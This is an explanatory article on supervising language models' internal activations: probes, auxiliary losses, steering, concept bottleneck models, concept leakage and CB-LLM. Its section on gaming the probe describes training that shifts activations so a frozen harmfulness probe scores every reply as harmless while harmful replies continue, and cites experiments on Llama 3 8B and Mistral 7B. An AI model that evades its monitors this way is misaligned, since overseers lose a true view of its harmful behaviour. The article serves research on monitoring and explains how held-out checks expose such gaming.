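# Supervising a language model's internal representations during training

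## What it means to supervise a model's internal representations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers normally train it by comparing its prediction of the next word with the word that actually came next, then slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right word more likely. Between input and output, the model computes a long series of intermediate vectors. This training grades only the output and does not specify what the vectors should contain. To supervise these internal representations, developers choose a property they can label, such as whether a passage concerns finance or whether a statement is true, and add a training target for the vectors themselves.

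Researchers hope to gain different things from supervising internal representations. A model that keeps an accurate internal record of the facts may make fewer mistakes, and labelled vectors would give people something to inspect and correct. Another reason is safety. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that training on outputs rewards replies that look aligned, and that a capable model may learn to produce them without acquiring the intended behaviour.

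### Activations and ordinary training

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation, also called a hidden state. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds something to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step in simplified form as

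h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. Since layers add, information from an early layer can remain readable many layers later even if no computation in between depends on it. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last activation by a matrix, which yields one score per token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

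Next-token training minimises a loss, the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the loss, which is its rate of change with respect to each parameter, to decide which way to move the parameters, and activations change only as a by-product.

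Fine-tuning continues the training process on an already working model, using a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole reply, a scoring procedure assigns the reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions, so that the new training does not damage the model's existing abilities.

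### Probes and the combined objective

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The usual linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers and blocked the gradient from the probe to the model so that measuring the model would not change it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a probe predicting the image's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, although the model's training had applied no loss directly to the layers in between.

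That drop occurs because later layers make the category easier for a simple classifier to extract. They cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that researchers have extracted sentence structure, factual associations and truthfulness from language models in this way. However, a powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the task on its own. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property.

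Supervision begins when the gradient is no longer blocked. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe training a model on several tasks at once in just these terms, as probing in which the model's own parameters may change. The objective becomes

L = L_task + λ·L_aux

L_task is the ordinary loss on outputs. L_aux is an auxiliary loss that depends on activations, such as the error of a probe that predicts the label "finance" from them. The number λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, the probe only measures the activations and has no effect on training. At λ = 0.1, a change that lowers the auxiliary loss by 1 reduces the total loss only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.1. At λ = 10, that limit rises to 10.

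The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* warns that if λ is too small, the task loss can overwhelm the added term, so that the model satisfies that term on easy inputs but handles hard ones through whatever representation is most efficient. The objective may also include several auxiliary terms, each with its own weight. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the general objective this way in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and note that developers may change the weights gradually during training.

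### Four ways to apply the supervision

The formula does not specify where the labelled activation is relative to the output, and that position matters more than the value of λ.

A side head is a small extra classifier on an intermediate layer, which developers train together with the model and then throw away. The idea predates current language models. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes an image classifier with two side heads, which predicted the same 1,000 categories as the main output and had their losses weighted by 0.3. The heads were meant to strengthen the gradient reaching the lower layers and to regularise the network (discourage it from fitting accidents of the training data). A follow-up, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), found that side heads helped less than hoped. Networks with and without them trained almost identically until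 late in training, when those with side heads levelled off at a slightly higher accuracy. Removing the lower head did no harm. A side head may still affect the finished model because it shares lower layers with the main output, but nothing forces the output to depend on the information the head uses.

A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its prediction on named concepts. The model first maps the input to a layer of these concepts, then computes its prediction from that layer alone. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. No fixed list of concepts captures everything in a text, so designers of generative models add an unlabelled channel beside the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues point out that this channel may end up determining most of the prediction. A concept's activation may also carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as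 leakage.

Other methods act on the activation h without adding a new layer. One method uses a loss that is zero when h lies on the desired side of a boundary and grows as h moves further onto the wrong side. Another adds a steering vector, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. Unlike a side head, steering changes the vector that later layers receive, so researchers can directly observe its effect on the output. Steering may also have unintended effects, since one direction can influence several features at once.

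Finally, a probe's score can serve as a reward. The model writes a reply, the probe scores the model's activations on that reply, and reinforcement learning favours replies with good scores. No gradient needs to pass through the probe. In a related design, the score determines which of two replies is labelled as preferred in a set of training comparisons. The probe replaces a human or automatic grader, and its errors become errors in the reward.

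### An activation that the output does not use

In a simple example, a model's last hidden state has two numbers, (h1, h2), and the model answers "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is σ(0·h1 + 2·h2), so the weight on h1 is zero. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Auxiliary training teaches the model to label whether a text is about finance or cooking, which has no bearing on the answer. Before this training, h1 is 0 for every text. Afterwards, it is +1 for finance and −1 for cooking.

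| Text | Topic | h1 before | h1 after | h2 | Probability of "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | finance | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.88 |
| B | finance | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.12 |
| C | cooking | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.88 |
| D | cooking | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.12 |

Before training, the best linear probe gets two of the four texts right, because h1 is constant and h2 is unrelated to the topic. After training, a probe on h1 gets all four right, though the model's outputs are unchanged. The formula implies that the output depends on h2 but not on h1, and an intervention, which means changing an activation by hand and observing the output, confirms this. For text A, setting h1 to −1 leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.88, while setting h2 to −1 lowers it to 0.12.

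L_task depends only on h2 and L_aux only on h1, so each reaches its minimum without affecting the other, and any positive λ gives the same result. The example shows that a probe can reach 100% accuracy while the auxiliary loss has no effect on the model's output, because a model need not use information that can be decoded from its activations. It doesn't show that auxiliary losses are useless, because in real networks the same parameters help produce many parts of an activation, and later layers may learn to use h1, especially if the label is relevant to the answer.

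Something close to this happens in practice. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained linear probes for six linguistic properties, removed every direction in the activations that a probe could use to find the property, and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe detected the beginning of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing fine-grained part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 12%. Some of that drop came from deleting so many directions, since deleting the same number at random cut accuracy to 56%. Across the six properties, how accurately a probe detected a property did not correlate with how important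 the property was for the model's predictions.

Those figures come from words that were visible in BERT's input. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered the score slightly, by about 0.8 points. An unchanged output is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may also store the information in a form that the removal missed, or may have finished using it in an earlier layer.

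A model's representations can contain information that it doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with roughly 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%. In a further comparison on the full task, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63% when the word vectors were trained from scratch instead of pretrained. Much of the information had apparently come from the pretrained vectors. Since unused information can remain after ordinary training without anyone intending it, an auxiliary loss can certainly add such information deliberately.

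### Three possible results and the evidence for each

Supervising a model's internal representations can make the model more reliable, make it more interpretable, or only teach it to satisfy the measurement. A model may become more reliable without becoming more interpretable, or the reverse.

Reliability is a property of a model's outputs, so evidence of greater reliability has to come from the model's behaviour on new data, preferably data that differ in kind from the training set. The model should be compared with one that had the same training without the auxiliary loss, because otherwise the gain may be due to extra data or extra training steps. Probe accuracy is not evidence of greater reliability, as the finance probe shows.

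In interpretability, the evidence for what an activation represents comes from intervening on it. If an activation stands for "finance", raising or lowering it should change the output accordingly. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for this test. The explanation must predict the size of the change in advance, and the intervention must put the model in the kind of state its training covered, since otherwise the result may reflect only how the model behaves in unfamiliar states. A successful intervention shows that the activation influences the output, but it does not explain the whole computation. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

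The remaining possibility is gaming the probe, which is an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the two-number model, suppose that h1 is +1 when a reply is harmful and −1 when it is harmless, while the words of the reply depend only on h2. A frozen probe, one whose parameters no longer change, classifies a reply as harmful when h1 is positive, and the auxiliary loss is max(0, 1 + h1). Training can bring this loss to zero by subtracting 2 from h1 everywhere. Then h1 is −1 for harmful replies and −3 for harmless ones, so the frozen probe classifies them all as harmless, although the replies themselves haven't changed. A new probe trained on the shifted activations would put its boundary at −2 and separate the two groups perfectly.

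*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports almost exactly this in real models. Its experiments used versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that comply with harmful requests. With frozen probes, the auxiliary loss went to zero, but a separate score of the replies' harmfulness, from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Updating the probe after each training step made harmfulness fall substantially. The lower score overstates the improvement, however, because many of the remaining replies, especially from Mistral, were garbled text and hardly any were explicit refusals.

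A held-out check, which is a measurement that plays no part in training, exposed the gaming. The harmfulness score was a held-out check because it judged the text of the replies, not the activations. Such a score loses some independence once researchers use it to pick the best version of a model. In these experiments, researchers used it to pick the version on one set of prompts, so they ran the final test on 40 prompts from a different set.

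Training a new probe is another such check, though a narrower one. After models were trained against updated probes, new linear probes still distinguished harmful from benign text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, likewise found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy in models of about one billion parameters. These results show that a monitor can still detect the property if its probe is retrained, but they don't show that the behaviour improved. Retraining a probe also requires correctly labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxic language but much harder to get for deception that leaves no trace in the text.

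## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of leakage

Researchers built concept bottlenecks for images long before they applied the idea to language models. As Koh, Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), systems from 2009 recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes, but networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Their paper gave a simple way to turn such a network into a bottleneck model, by resizing one layer to have one number per concept and adding a loss that trains each number to predict its concept.

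### Two mappings and three ways to train them

The first mapping, g, takes an image x and produces k concept values, such as the probability that a bird has black wings. The second, f, predicts the label from those values alone, giving f(g(x)). Each training example consists of an image x, its true concepts c and its true label y. L_C is the concept error summed over all k concepts, and L_Y is the label error. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

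| Scheme | g minimises | f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum |

In independent training, f learns from true concept values but receives g's imperfect predictions at test time. Sequential training fits f to those predictions instead. Joint training uses the combined objective from the previous section and is the only scheme in which the label error can change what g computes.

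### Birds and knee X-rays

The bird dataset, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts from it, such as wing colour and beak shape. They also used a medical dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The X-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

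| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted model | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted model with a side head for concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the unrestricted model trained on all of them. On birds, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The side head gave the lowest error on birds, but the label did not depend on the head's concept predictions, so correcting a concept could not change the label.

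Koh and colleagues also found some evidence that bottleneck models are more reliable when images change between training and test. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted model got 62.7% of the birds wrong, against 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so g was trained on each concept against many backgrounds, which made any one background less useful for predicting the concept. The researchers warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test.

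The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct the concepts it predicts. To simulate this, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting only two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. The bird result is a best case, because the simulated expert made no mistakes and the researchers had given all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote.

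Correcting the concept values helped most after independent training, in which f learned from the true values. In one jointly trained X-ray model with λ lowered from 1 to 0.01, supplying the true values slightly increased the error. If the model had used its concept values only to describe the X-ray, correcting them should not have increased the error.

### How a concept carries more than its name

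Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training X-ray models with a single concept each. Such a model should do badly, because one concept gives little information about the grade. When only the tenth concept was used, a model that received its true value had an error of 0.80. Independent training gave 0.79 and sequential training 0.75, but joint training gave 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The jointly trained model's single concept value must have carried a lot of information about the grade besides the concept.

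This is leakage, and a small example shows why joint training produces it. Suppose a model must distinguish crows from ravens using one concept, "black wings", which both birds have. If g gives 0.99 for every photo, f can only guess. Suppose instead that g gives 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Anyone inspecting the model reads both values as "present", but f can compute the probability of "raven" as σ(100·(p − 0.945)), where p is the concept probability and σ is the function from the previous section that maps any number to between 0 and 1.

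| Photo | Black wings? | p | Probability of "raven" | The same after a person sets p to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.996 |
| Raven | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The label loss falls from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to 0.01. The concept loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.06, since 0.90 is still a fairly confident "yes". With these numbers, leaking lowers the total loss for any λ below about 14. A larger λ does not rule out leakage, because the model can use a smaller gap, such as 0.98 against 0.99, and compensate with larger weights in f.

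In the last column, a user who correctly confirms that a crow's wings are black changes the model's answer from right to wrong. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports this effect in real models. Sequential and joint models that passed on probabilities lost accuracy as the researchers corrected more concepts, and some still chose the wrong label when every concept was right.

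*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concepts can leak information even when g is trained without the label, so that its training does not reward leakage. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", with every 4 and 5 removed from the data. The true concept values were therefore always "no", and f should have scored 50%. With sequential training it scored 69%, because a concept's predicted probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so small differences between the probabilities describe the digit's shape, and f can learn to use them.

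Margeloiu and colleagues found another problem, which even independent training did not solve. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. A model may well infer leg colour from the rest of the bird, since species have fixed combinations of features. This evidence is weak because the researchers suspect that saliency maps may be unsuited to these models.

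### What the remedies cost

Rounding removes the signal in the crow example, since 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1. A model has hard concepts if its output layer receives only yes-or-no values, and soft concepts if it receives probabilities. Havasi and colleagues trained the two parts of a hard model separately on true labels. To classify a photo, they drew 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the predicted probabilities and averaged the resulting predictions. The middle column below counts a photo only if the model got all 112 concepts right.

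| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never described a bird correctly but still identified the species 82.1% of the time, so its species accuracy is no evidence that its explanations are right. Models with hard concepts scored about three points lower than the best soft model. The real gap may be larger, since the hard models had a two-layer output network and the soft ones only a single linear layer. Part of the gap came from predicting each concept separately, which prevents a model from learning that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. Predicting the concepts in sequence, each one given those before it, closed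 most of the gap but took about twice as much training time.

Hard concepts, which are either yes or no, can leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured more about the digit images than one would expect. Each concept carries at most one bit, but enough of them together can identify an image.

Independent training lowers accuracy slightly when the concepts cover everything that matters for the label, as in the X-ray task, but it can lower accuracy a lot when they don't. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 bird concepts, and an independent model then identified only 47.6% of the birds.

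The third remedy is the unlabelled extra channel mentioned in the previous section. Steerling-8B, a language model covered later, also uses one. With 500 extra activations alongside the same 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's model identified 73.3% of the birds. But extra capacity does not by itself keep other information out of the named concepts. In an artificial task with three unrelated concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues left one unlabelled and gave the model a spare activation for it. The spare activation did not reliably learn the unlabelled concept, and the two named concepts still carried information about each other.

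Koh and colleagues had also warned that an extra channel may carry the named concepts too, in which case correcting a concept has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga found exactly that when training a model with a large extra channel on the usual joint loss. The proposed solution is a further loss,

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with every named concept set to its true value), y)

which trains f to give the right label after a person has corrected all the concepts. With a high weight on this term, corrections worked and accuracy stayed high. This probably also explains why Havasi and colleagues had no such trouble with their own extra channel, since they too trained f on true concept values alongside the unlabelled ones.

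Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign. An accurate model needs the information that an incomplete concept list leaves out, and leaking it does no harm as long as the information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites. As evidence, the paper compares the five largest weights each model gives to each species. The model with the extra channel shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model, about as many as two independent models shared with each other. Without L_int, it shared 2.0.

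That comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 of them can have a large combined effect. They must matter, since the extra channel raised accuracy by 26 points. The experiment is good evidence that a leaky model can remain correctable, but weaker evidence that it remains interpretable, because someone reading the 22 concepts still cannot tell why the model got those additional birds right. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a leak-free model with the same 22 concepts explains no more and makes far more mistakes.

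### Concept labels from vision-language models

All of these methods need concept labels, which are expensive when experts have to provide them. Many recent systems instead get them from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this. A model can score how similar an image is to the concept's name, a detector can search the image for the concept, or a chatbot-style model can answer a yes-or-no question about it.

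The quality of these labels varies widely. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the labels supplied with three datasets. On birds, the detector Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true concepts it found). On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, its precision was 0.18. The researchers suspect that artificial images differ too much from the data used to train these models.

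*Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), measured what happens to the finished bottleneck models. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores at most about 0.5 on the concepts. The task on faces was to predict the person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes.

| Source of concept labels | Faces: task | Faces: concepts | Birds: task | Birds: concepts | Shapes: task | Shapes: concepts |
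|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels, all images | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Image-text similarity | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Object detector | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Dataset's own labels, 340 images | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the second row, task accuracy is no guide to concept quality. The similarity-based model beat the fully labelled one at predicting gender, and nearly matched it on bird species even though its concepts were no better than guesses. A developer who checked only the task score would have no reason to suspect that the explanations were wrong.

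Leakage explains only part of this. The 2025 study measured leakage as how well the concepts least related to the label could predict it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On faces, leakage was 0.41 with the dataset's labels and 0.92 with the detector's. On birds, it was 0.10 with the dataset's labels and 0.02 or less for every machine-labelled model. Bad labels can therefore produce wrong concepts without unusually high leakage by this measure.

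The last row of the table suggests an improvement that needs few labeled images. The 2026 method uses a pretrained model's image vectors to spread the labels of 340 images to similar images. Some of its lead on birds probably comes from those vectors, since replacing one pretrained model with another raised the task score from 0.80 to 0.88. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) calls the bird labels very noisy and reports that a machine annotator generally did better after seeing example images of the concept.

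Many of these models also have a flaw that better labels cannot fix. If g multiplies the image vector h by a matrix W_c, and f multiplies the result by W_f, the output is W_f·W_c·h, which is just h multiplied by a single matrix. With enough concepts, f can undo whatever g did. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that even a concept layer with random weights can then support accurate predictions. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. Their linear models still classified over 85% of images correctly in a task with 100 categories.

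When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside g, the choice of concepts began to matter. The non-linear model reached 85.5% accuracy with sensible concepts, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to the same image vectors. Random strings lowered the model's accuracy by roughly 25 points, to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The concept labels were similarity scores, and an image's similarity to a meaningless string still depends on what the image shows, much as the probability of "is a 4" depended on the shape of digits that were never 4s.

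## Concept bottlenecks added to existing language models

Concept labels can be even harder to get for text than for images, because an annotator may have to read a whole review to decide whether it complains about the service. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, added a bottleneck to models such as BERT. They used concepts like "food" and "ambiance", which a restaurant review could treat positively, negatively or not at all. ChatGPT suggested further concepts and filled in missing labels. Joint training gave better task and concept scores than independent or sequential training, but ordinary fine-tuning usually gave the best task scores. Like Tan and Yuan's models, the Text Bottleneck Model, also from 2023, did not generate text. It relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, which restricted it to about 250 texts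 per dataset.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome both limits. They added a concept layer to an existing language model and trained the two together. One version of the resulting model, CB-LLM, classifies text and another generates it.

### From a list of concepts to a classifier

The classifier experiments used four datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews and Yelp contains reviews of businesses, both labelled positive or negative. AG News has news items on four topics, and DBpedia has encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

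Sun and colleagues got their concepts by asking ChatGPT, once per class, for features that often appear in texts of that class. For negative Yelp reviews, they gave four examples, including "overpriced" and "unappetizing food", and asked for 100 more. The lists contained 208 concepts for SST2 and 476 for DBpedia, and the counts for the other two datasets fell in between.

Each text then needs a score for each concept. Asking a language model about every pair would take about 267 million queries on DBpedia. The researchers instead used a sentence embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If E(x) is the vector for text x and E(c_j) the vector for the name of concept j, the score is

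S_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x)

Scoring all of DBpedia this way took under two hours. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed almost nine hours to label 1,000 of its texts.

Similarity is a crude measure, since a complaint about prices may resemble both "overpriced" and "great value for the price". Automatic concept correction adjusts the scores using the text's correct class, which the classifier will later have to predict. ChatGPT listed each concept for a particular class, so the method keeps a score only if it is positive and its concept was listed for the text's class, and sets all other scores to zero. The table shows this rule applied, with invented scores, to a negative review that praises the lobster but complains about the price.

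| Concept | Listed for | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | negative | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rude staff | negative | −0.05 | 0 |
| Great value for the price | positive | 0.40 | 0 |
| Amazing flavors | positive | 0.50 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes "great value for the price", but it also removes "amazing flavors", which was true of the review.

Training then adjusts the language model and the concept layer together, so that the layer's output, one number per concept, becomes as similar as possible to the list of corrected scores. Once that is done, a final linear layer learns to predict the class. It receives the concept activations a, with negative values set to zero, and minimises

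L_CE(W·a + b, y) + λ·R(W)

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss and R penalises large weights. R consists almost entirely of the sum of the weights' absolute values, a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The contribution of concept j to class i is W_ij·a_j, and the concepts with the largest contributions serve as the explanation.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
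|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| 2023 approach, 1,000 labelled texts | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

All of these models start from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. With correction, the CB-LLM comes within about half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on SST2 and AG News and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. Results with GPT-2 are a little worse, and the gap on AG News is almost two points. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version clearly outperforms the 2023 approach, but with RoBERTa it does so only on AG News.

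Correction raised accuracy by one to five points, though not necessarily by making the concepts more accurate. After correction, every concept with a non-zero target belongs to the right class, so the concept layer learns the class along with the concepts. Even if the names in the two Yelp lists were meaningless, a layer that learned to activate one list for positive reviews and the other for negative ones would classify well. The concept labels already contain the class, so it does not have to leak into the concepts during training, as it did in the bird and X-ray models. The accuracy comparison is still fair, since the finished classifier takes only the text as input.

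### Whether the explanations are right

Some explanations are plainly wrong. Sun and colleagues list the top five concepts for a few randomly chosen texts. For a favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the top concept is "engaging podcasts", and the others include "quick and easy setup", "thorough examinations" and "engaging storytelling". All five are features of positive reviews, as expected from the correction step, but only "engaging storytelling" clearly describes this one. Explanations for AG News look better. For a baseball report, they include "record-breaking performances" and "team rankings and standings".

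The researchers also paid crowd workers to judge the classifier. In one task, workers saw a concept and the five texts that activated it most, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched. The CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the comparison model 2.75, but on the SST2 dataset both scored 3.47. In the other task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction, and they preferred the CB-LLM's in about half of their answers.

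The studies were small, with five concepts and five texts per dataset and three workers per question. The concepts were also the five with the highest activations, so the results are weak evidence about the hundreds of others. More seriously, the paper gives two accounts of what the method was compared with. The main text names the 2023 approach, while the appendix describes a random baseline, with random texts in one task and randomly chosen concepts in the other. The appendix's sample question fits the random baseline, since one of its two models supposedly calls a review negative because of "excellent odor removal". Beating random explanations is a much weaker result than beating another method.

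Sun and colleagues also tested a concept by deleting it. When they removed "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained of high prices, so the concept affects the output, and mostly on reviews where it should. The 79% would be more informative if compared with the share of price complaints among negative reviews whose predictions did not change. The researchers say the deletion makes predictions fairer, because people disagree about what counts as expensive. It probably also made them less accurate, since a classifier that was right 98% of the time had presumably classified most of those reviews correctly.

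In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) propose a more systematic test. For each prediction, they remove the concepts that support it most and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. A large difference shows that the model relies on those concepts but, as they point out, not that the concepts' names are correct.

### Generating text with an unlabelled channel

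A classifier chooses among a few classes, but a text generator must choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands. Suppose a generator has one concept for each of the four AG News topics, and throughout a sports article the "sport" activation stays at 10 and the other three at 0. The concept layer then affects every word choice in the same way. It can make "team" and "goal" more likely throughout the article, but it carries no information about whether the next word should be a noun or a verb. Ranjbar and colleagues found a milder form of this limit on a much narrower task, filling in a missing verb. Their concept-based model ranked the possible words less well than a matched model without concepts.

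Sun and colleagues therefore put an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer. If c is the vector of concept activations and u the unlabelled vector, the score for each possible next token comes from

W_c·c + W_u·u + b

The danger is that u already contains the topic, in which case the model can ignore c. To prevent this, the researchers used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn opposite goals. A linear classifier learns to predict the topic from u, while the unlabelled layer learns to make that classifier's probabilities as even as possible. The layer's loss is the sum of p·log p over the topics. With four topics, it is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each topic 0.25, so lowering the loss removes what the classifier can use. The full objective is

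L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λ·R(W_c)

L_c trains the concept layer to predict the labels, and L_t is the ordinary next-token loss. L_e evens out the probabilities, and L_d trains the classifier to predict the topic. The researchers discard this classifier after training.

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B and used the datasets' class labels as concepts. To measure steerability, they set the target concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the target class. Perplexity measures how poorly an unmodified Llama 3 8B predicts the generated text, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

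| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept detection, CB-LLM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, without adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept detection, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Steerability, CB-LLM | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability, without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
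| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

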